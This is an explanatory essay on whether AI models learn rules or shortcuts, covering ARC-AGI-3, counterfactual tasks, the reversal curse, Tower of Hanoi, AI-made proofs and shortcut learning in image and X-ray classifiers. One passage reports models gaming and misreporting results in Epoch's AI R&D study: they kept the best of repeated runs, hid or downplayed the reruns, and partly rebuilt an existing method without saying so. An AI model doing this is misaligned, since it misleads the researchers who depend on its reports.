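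### Practice on similar puzzles

Unique tasks prevent a model from memorizing answers, but a developer can still train it on many similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how. A model generates new tasks in the ARC style and solves them, a checker confirms which solutions are right, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to those solutions. After enough repetitions, the model has practiced on millions of puzzles, and few private tasks are new to it.

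The foundation believes this has happened to both versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of integers and didn't mention ARC or any colors, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's color scheme.

That shows that ARC data were in the model's training, but not how much difference they made. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the color scheme from them without practicing on any synthetic puzzles. The 2025 competition is better evidence of how much practice on synthetic puzzles helps, and it shows that such practice doesn't guarantee a high score. The winning team, from NVIDIA, openly used synthetic puzzles along with test-time training, but its 4-billion-parameter model got only 24%. The practice may help a larger model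 more.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise only explains how to reply.

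The player has to explore, work out the mechanics, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs.

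Only 25 of the games are public and the other 110 are private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. Before the launch, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, in 90-minute sessions (its post on the data counts 458 people). Around ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level.

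In the replays from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all 10 players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the public games are the easier ones.

### Counting actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it level by level. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, then

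level score = (h / a)²

with a cap of 1.15, so that one lucky exploit can't dominate. (The equation in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 1.32.) An unfinished level scores zero. The baseline is the median player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but found that a single lucky choice early in a level could then set the standard. Since people who got stuck don't count, the baseline for a hard level comes from the better players.

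Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. The total is the average over all games. Suppose a model plays a six-level game like this:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
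| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | unfinished | 0% |

On level 3, the model is three-quarters as efficient as the baseline, so it scores 0.75², or about 0.56. The weighted scores total about 6.5 out of a possible 21, or 31% for the game, even though the model finished four of the six levels at a reasonable pace.

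People also score low under this formula. OpenAI used the published replays to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Beating only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, earns 1/21 of the game's full score, or 4.8%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and nothing else would score about 0.5%, which was the best result at launch.

The formula counts only actions that affect the game, so a model's score does not depend on how long it reasons between moves. Counting actions fits the part of Chollet's idea of efficiency that concerns experience, since every action gives the player a new observation, but it leaves out computation.

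### What went wrong in spring 2026

In the first ARC-AGI-3 results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of these two models' replays and reasoning records with the help of coding agents and checked the findings by hand.

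Most often, a model noticed what an action did without working out its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never formed a plan to copy the pattern in the corner by turning the container and then dipping it.

Both models also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, so their knowledge of other games hindered them. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and spent its actions playing it that way.

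The third pattern is the most relevant to whether a model has learned a rule or something that merely agrees with it. Finishing a level, like giving a correct answer in training, is weak evidence that the player has understood the rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleports the active character. The level was forgiving enough for this theory to work. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching their shapes, and Opus stuck to a version of its theory and never recovered.

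The two models failed in rather different ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among several others, but didn't commit to it. (ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get its reasoning in writing, so the replays behind this comparison aren't the ones behind its score.)

### What the harness keeps

All of these models played through the same harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the best result so far, but OpenAI found that surprisingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

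OpenAI's models reason privately before each action. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the model's visible reply, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 42 screens, even at one character per cell.

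OpenAI changed two settings. It let the model keep its private reasoning, and it replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the system summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

The foundation had deliberately chosen a bare harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help to approach a new task, and that a clever harness would measure the intelligence of the people who built it. As evidence, the paper cites a harness that Duke University researchers developed on three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

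That is a good argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but a weaker one against letting a model keep its own reasoning, which isn't specific to games. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. They had no notepad or code interpreter, and neither of OpenAI's two settings provides either. For comparing models with people, letting the model keep its reasoning seems fairer. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and for seeing whether a model writes down what it will need later.

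Scores depend on the model as well as the harness. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol remained below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the reasoning state and uses compaction. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The December figures in the table come from Faisal.

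| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | no figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |

ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7%, even with the effort set to "none". Preserved reasoning seems unlikely to account for the whole gain, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little to preserve. Better handling of the long record probably matters as well.

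Other teams improved scores by giving models external memory. The harness in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights. ARC Prize disregards public-set scores when it judges progress, since a harness designer can study those games. Frieder's entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition had its agents try a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The winner, Tufa Labs, finished with 72.56%.

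### How Astra played

Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were, what the controls did and which steps came next. One entry begins "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. Other notes set out rules and whole sequences of moves. Earlier models had also kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

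ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another script to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had lacked this kind of check when it stuck with its theory about the teleporting click. Checking predictions against the next screen helps because a wrong theory soon makes wrong predictions.

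With the provider adapter and no such tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Once the models had worked out the mechanics, they tended to be about as efficient as people. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

### Practice, cost and general intelligence

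The worry about practice also applies to ARC-AGI-3, because a lab could generate thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model on them. The foundation's paper describes this as a form of overfitting that the foundation wants to discount, but keeping most of the games private doesn't prevent it. ARC Prize's account of Astra includes no information about the model's training data.

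Some evidence suggests that models have improved at more than grid games. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomized challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Much of the game would have been familiar, though, because it is a sequel. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also hard to attribute to practice on grid games. But if a model did practice on many similar games, its score would mean less by Chollet's own standard, which gives less credit for a skill the more experience it took to acquire. The number of actions in a test measures only the experience a model gets during the test, not its earlier practice.

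The paper also argued that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback to train on, whereas human reasoning has no such limits. Five months later, Astra played private games, designed not to resemble any existing ones, more efficiently than most people. Either the claim was too strong or Astra had a lot of relevant training, and outsiders can't tell which from the scores alone.

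Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Running Astra with the standard harness cost even more, from $26,098 to $49,791 depending on the effort setting. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Much cheaper systems can also do well, as the competition entries show. Frieder's ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor.

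ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch, before any model had come close to a full score, that even a full score wouldn't be proof. The games are small and deterministic, with a goal set in advance, whereas many real problems have no agreed goal and rules that change.

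According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will probably be harder to score. In the earlier versions, the designers knew the right grid or the winning position in advance, but they can't know the answer in advance if the task is to come up with something nobody has thought of.

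## Problems that are reworded, lengthened or new to everyone

A puzzle with a new rule tests whether a model can find the rule. Researchers can also take a task a model already does well, keep its rule, and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a word problem. A model that has learned the rule should do about as well as before. If its accuracy falls, it may have relied on a shortcut. But the change may also have made the task harder, which could explain some or all of the fall.

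Most of the famous results of this kind come from models that companies have since replaced several times over.

### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions behind familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which works like ordinary addition except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 25 + 36 is 61. In base 9, the ones column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the solver writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

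*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a task as a function that turns an input into an output in a particular world. The test compares a model's answers to the same input in the usual world and in an altered one. It had 11 altered tasks, and the models tested included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

A model could fail the altered task because it misread the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question that depends on the altered convention, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). The models usually passed this check and still did substantially worse on the altered task, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. They mostly scored above chance, so they had learned part of a general procedure, along with habits that worked only on the usual version.

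People would also make more mistakes in base 9, but a person with a pencil and enough time could get nearly every sum right. The models of 2023 did not, even when they could write out their working.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same kind of habit in spring 2026, when they played unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games as if the games were Breakout or Tetris. Scores on those games were far higher by September, which suggests that the habit has become much weaker. A model that can write and run a few lines of code has little trouble with base 9 itself.

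### A clause that doesn't matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems, and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. Models' accuracy varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed.

Chance alone would produce some of that variation. A model that gets 90% of such problems right will typically score about three points above or below 90 on a set of 100. A small drop on a single set of that size is therefore weak evidence that a model had memorized the original problems.

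Accuracy fell much more on the irrelevant-clause test. In an invented problem of the same type, Mara picks 40 plums on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, but five of Tuesday's plums are smaller than average, and the question is how many plums she has. The answer is 70, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 65. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, lost 17.5 points.

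School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so using every number usually works on ordinary test sets but fails here. People make this mistake too, and someone could defend the answer 65 by arguing that the problem must have mentioned the small plums for a reason. That argument is weak for plums, but it means the test partly measures how a model infers what the problem's writer intended.

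The gap between 65 and 17.5 points already suggested in 2024 that better models were less vulnerable. Both figures come from models more than two years old, so neither is evidence that a current model would subtract the plums.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. It was right only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the celebrity child.

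Tests on real celebrities are hard to interpret, because Tom Cruise appears online far more often than his mother does. Berglund's team therefore invented people and fine-tuned models on facts about them. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives one of the training sentences, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the fine-tuned models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

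The cause is largely how language models are trained. They learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on that sentence rewards predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing two kinds of model. On a reversal task, GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides, scored about 80%, while Llama, an ordinary next-token model, scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

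*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the next-token objective but trained models on every passage twice, once forward and once backward with names and titles left intact. The backward version of the sentence above would be "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversals. More data alone doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

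This is a failure of recall more than of reasoning. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from text in the prompt than from text they had been fine-tuned on. Adding the inferences to the fine-tuning data narrowed the gap. Current models probably still have this weakness for facts that appear in only one order in their training data, since they still learn mainly by predicting the next token. Users will seldom notice it when they ask about famous people or when the model can look things up.

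### Known words in new combinations

A person who learns a new verb, say "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for this ability in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their artificial language, SCAN, has about 21,000 commands that translate into actions, such as "walk twice", which becomes WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language tasks before transformers, from scratch on some of the commands.

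| What the training commands left out | Best accuracy on the test commands |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination with "jump", which appears only alone | 1.2% |

The networks were trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but they almost never got "jump twice" right. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would have hidden this failure completely, as it did with the matrix puzzles.

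In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had a language model break each SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those in order (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model got at least 99% right, including on the long commands. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it got 16%, so it could do the task but needed to be shown how to divide it up.

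The "jump" test no longer works on a model trained on the web, because the training data contains "jump" in countless combinations. Lake and Baroni knew exactly what their networks had never seen, which nobody outside a lab can know about a chatbot. Their result still holds for small networks trained from scratch. Newer results show that large models can recombine words, but not how much experience with a word they need first.

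### Ten disks and 1,023 moves

A problem can also be made longer without changing its rule. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that can be made any size. They compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1, with otherwise similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

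The plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero for both on large puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limitation that reasoning only postpones.

A simpler explanation for much of this is the length of the solutions. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks requires moving the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is T(n) = 2·T(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is p^(2ⁿ − 1).

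| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right in the Tower of Hanoi will almost always solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with fifteen, although it applies the rule equally well in both. A single score for the whole solution can't distinguish a model that no longer follows the rule from one that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves.

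Constant slips don't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee's team suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model had learned a well-known puzzle better than a less common one, the kind of unevenness Wu and colleagues had found.

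The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It makes three objections of unequal strength.

The clearest objection is that the study counted models as failing river crossings that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. This invalidates the results for those cases, but not for the 11-move case.

Another objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Each move takes roughly ten tokens to write, so a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 and a thirteen-disk solution about 80,000, while the study allowed 64,000. The limit can therefore explain the failures from about thirteen disks up, but the models were already failing at around ten.

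The remaining objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and here the reply is more convincing than the paper it criticizes. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a three-line recipe generates them all, while a river crossing takes few moves but the solver has to search for them. Several models wrote a correct program for printing the 15-disk solution when they were asked for a program instead of a list of moves. This shows that they knew the recipe, which is a standard textbook example, but not that they could have found it themselves. In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues found that the models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the recipe, and they saw this as further evidence of weak reasoning. The result fits better with trouble carrying out a long procedure than with trouble finding one.

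Errors need not accumulate if they are caught along the way. If a checker detects every wrong move and the model gets one more try, a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails twice in a row on only one move in a million. Its chance of finishing the ten-disk tower rises from 36% to 99.9%. Similarly, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had separate model calls vote on each move of a 20-disk tower, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Systems built from such models can therefore avoid the collapse that occurs when a model writes out a long solution in one go.

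### Problems with no known answer

Every test so far used problems with known answers, so a model may have seen something similar. In 2026, models solved problems that nobody had solved before. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof, so one that only looks right won't pass.

**The Navier–Stokes equations** describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down had been an open question for about 90 years. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an internal model in separate groups,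 and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged their insights. Willison quotes the company's figures of 88 hours to the proof, 17 more for the Lean version, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

Because of the outside force, the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began using the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if the central idea came from people, the result is better evidence that models can carry out an approach than that they can come up with one.

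**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** makes a cleaner case. It concerns polynomials in n bits whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much the value changes when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, uses this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3

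Flipping x4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x1 changes f by 0.2, but only when x2 is 1, so x1 and x2 each have an influence of 0.02. The influence of x3 is 0.01. Knowing x4 alone removes about 86% of the variance of f.

The conjecture, now a theorem, is that some input bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree, however many bits there are. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. This lets it predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without exponentially more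 reads.

PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on its third day. PSI then set it to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. Experts have read and understood the argument, and can see that it builds on earlier ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August told PSI that it brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof eventually, and doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed beyond the model.

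**The Riemann hypothesis**, proposed in 1859, implies the tightest possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers strays from a simple formula. On November 20 Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with Claude over months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers checked that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

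Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting long ago. One of those proofs, Stepanov's, depends on counting some points several times over, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy problem and found the right place to try them on the real one. Claude then proposed a substitute for the repeated counting, along with many other steps, and "far outpaced" Alpöge toward the end. Adapting a proof to a setting where its main ingredient seems to be missing takes abstract reasoning at a level few people reach.

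Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That may well be true of this proof, but it doesn't hold up as a general claim about research mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's observation that Alpöge guided the AI for months, whereas most of the several hundred results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Those results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, and its central construction "completely new" and bizarre.

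So the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly adapt solutions they have seen is false. But the proofs don't show how often models succeed. OpenAI's September run attempted every open Millennium problem, used about 300 billion tokens, and solved one. A benchmark score also counts failures, whereas a problem counts as solved after one correct proof, and Lean rejects incorrect attempts. The proofs also came from teams of agents or months of collaboration, so they don't show how well a single model would do in one unchecked pass.

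### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean, so finding out whether a training method works means running it and measuring the result, and the measurement is noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested how models cope with this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, with no internet access. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

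On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 reached 2% in Epoch's full report, which is no real improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a change has no effect on the average score and each run varies by about one point, the best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 points above that average. The models' records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Lean won't accept a false proof however many times it is submitted, which may partly explain why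 the same generation of models looks so much stronger in mathematics.

Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a known one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after some discouraging experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Knowing the method wasn't enough in the disk puzzle either, but this task was harder because the models had to judge which experiments to believe.

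Epoch calls these results early. They are a reasonable measure of the task tested, but because it involves only one invention, they are a poor basis for a claim about all research.

### Which weaknesses remain

The results on SCAN and base-9 sums are now weak evidence of what the best models can do. People still cite them, along with the result on irrelevant plums, as descriptions of "neural networks" or "language models" in general. That was defensible when the results came out, but for a model from December 2026 they are useful at best as tests to repeat.

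The reversal curse is more likely to affect current models, because it comes from a training objective that labs still use. Long procedures also remain risky when nothing checks the steps. If a model solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi 36% of the time, one that makes a tenth as many errors per move could still fail with fifteen disks. Both problems are narrower than a general inability to reason, and both have known remedies.

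Epoch's result shows the most serious weakness, because it involves recent models and a task that matters. The models had plenty of computing power and, in some runs, the answer, but they were bad at judging whether their own idea had worked. In most fields outside mathematics, that judgment is a large part of the reasoning.

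## Why accuracy falls when the data change

The tests in the last two sections changed a task on purpose to find out which rule a model had learned, but data also change in ordinary use. A model that did well in testing can start making more mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a wildlife camera to another forest. A common cause is that the model relied on a shortcut, such as the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records.

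### A cow classifier that looks at grass

In the standard example of a shortcut, image classifiers failed to recognize cows on beaches because the cows in their training photos mostly stood on grass (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photos of each. In these photos, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, so the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape does so 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

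| Rule | Training photos | Held-out photos, same source | Half of each animal on grass | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Go by shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the two cues' errors are independent, the cues disagree on 14% of the training photos. These are made up of the 9.5% of all training photos where only the background is right and the 4.5% where only the animal's shape is right. Because the background is right more often when the cues disagree, the most accurate rule for the training photos uses only the background.

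A network may also learn a shortcut because it is easier. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), research suggests that image classifiers tend to learn easy features instead of the ones that define an object, as long as the easy ones are enough to classify the training images. Detecting a large green area takes far less computation than recognizing a cow from any angle. Once a network classifies by background, its loss is already low on 95% of the photos, and only the few photos of cows on sand and camels on grass still favor learning the animals' shapes.

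The held-out photos contain the same shortcut, as the test records did in the asthma case. A developer who used these photos to choose between the two rules would pick the wrong one, because it scores five points higher on them.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every part of an image, couldn't have taken this shortcut, so a network's design also affects which rule it learns. Animals take shortcuts too, as when rats that seemed to tell colors apart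 in a maze were smelling the paint.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

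A model trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The combined test had inflated the first score. The model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than on either original source. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient got 0.861 without using the images.

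Zech's team trained a network to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture helped, but the network could identify the hospital from most regions of an image alone.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates cause the problem, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how many of those cases came from each source varied.

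| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models did better in the internal test but probably worse in Indiana. The decline is less certain than the internal gain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases.

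Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

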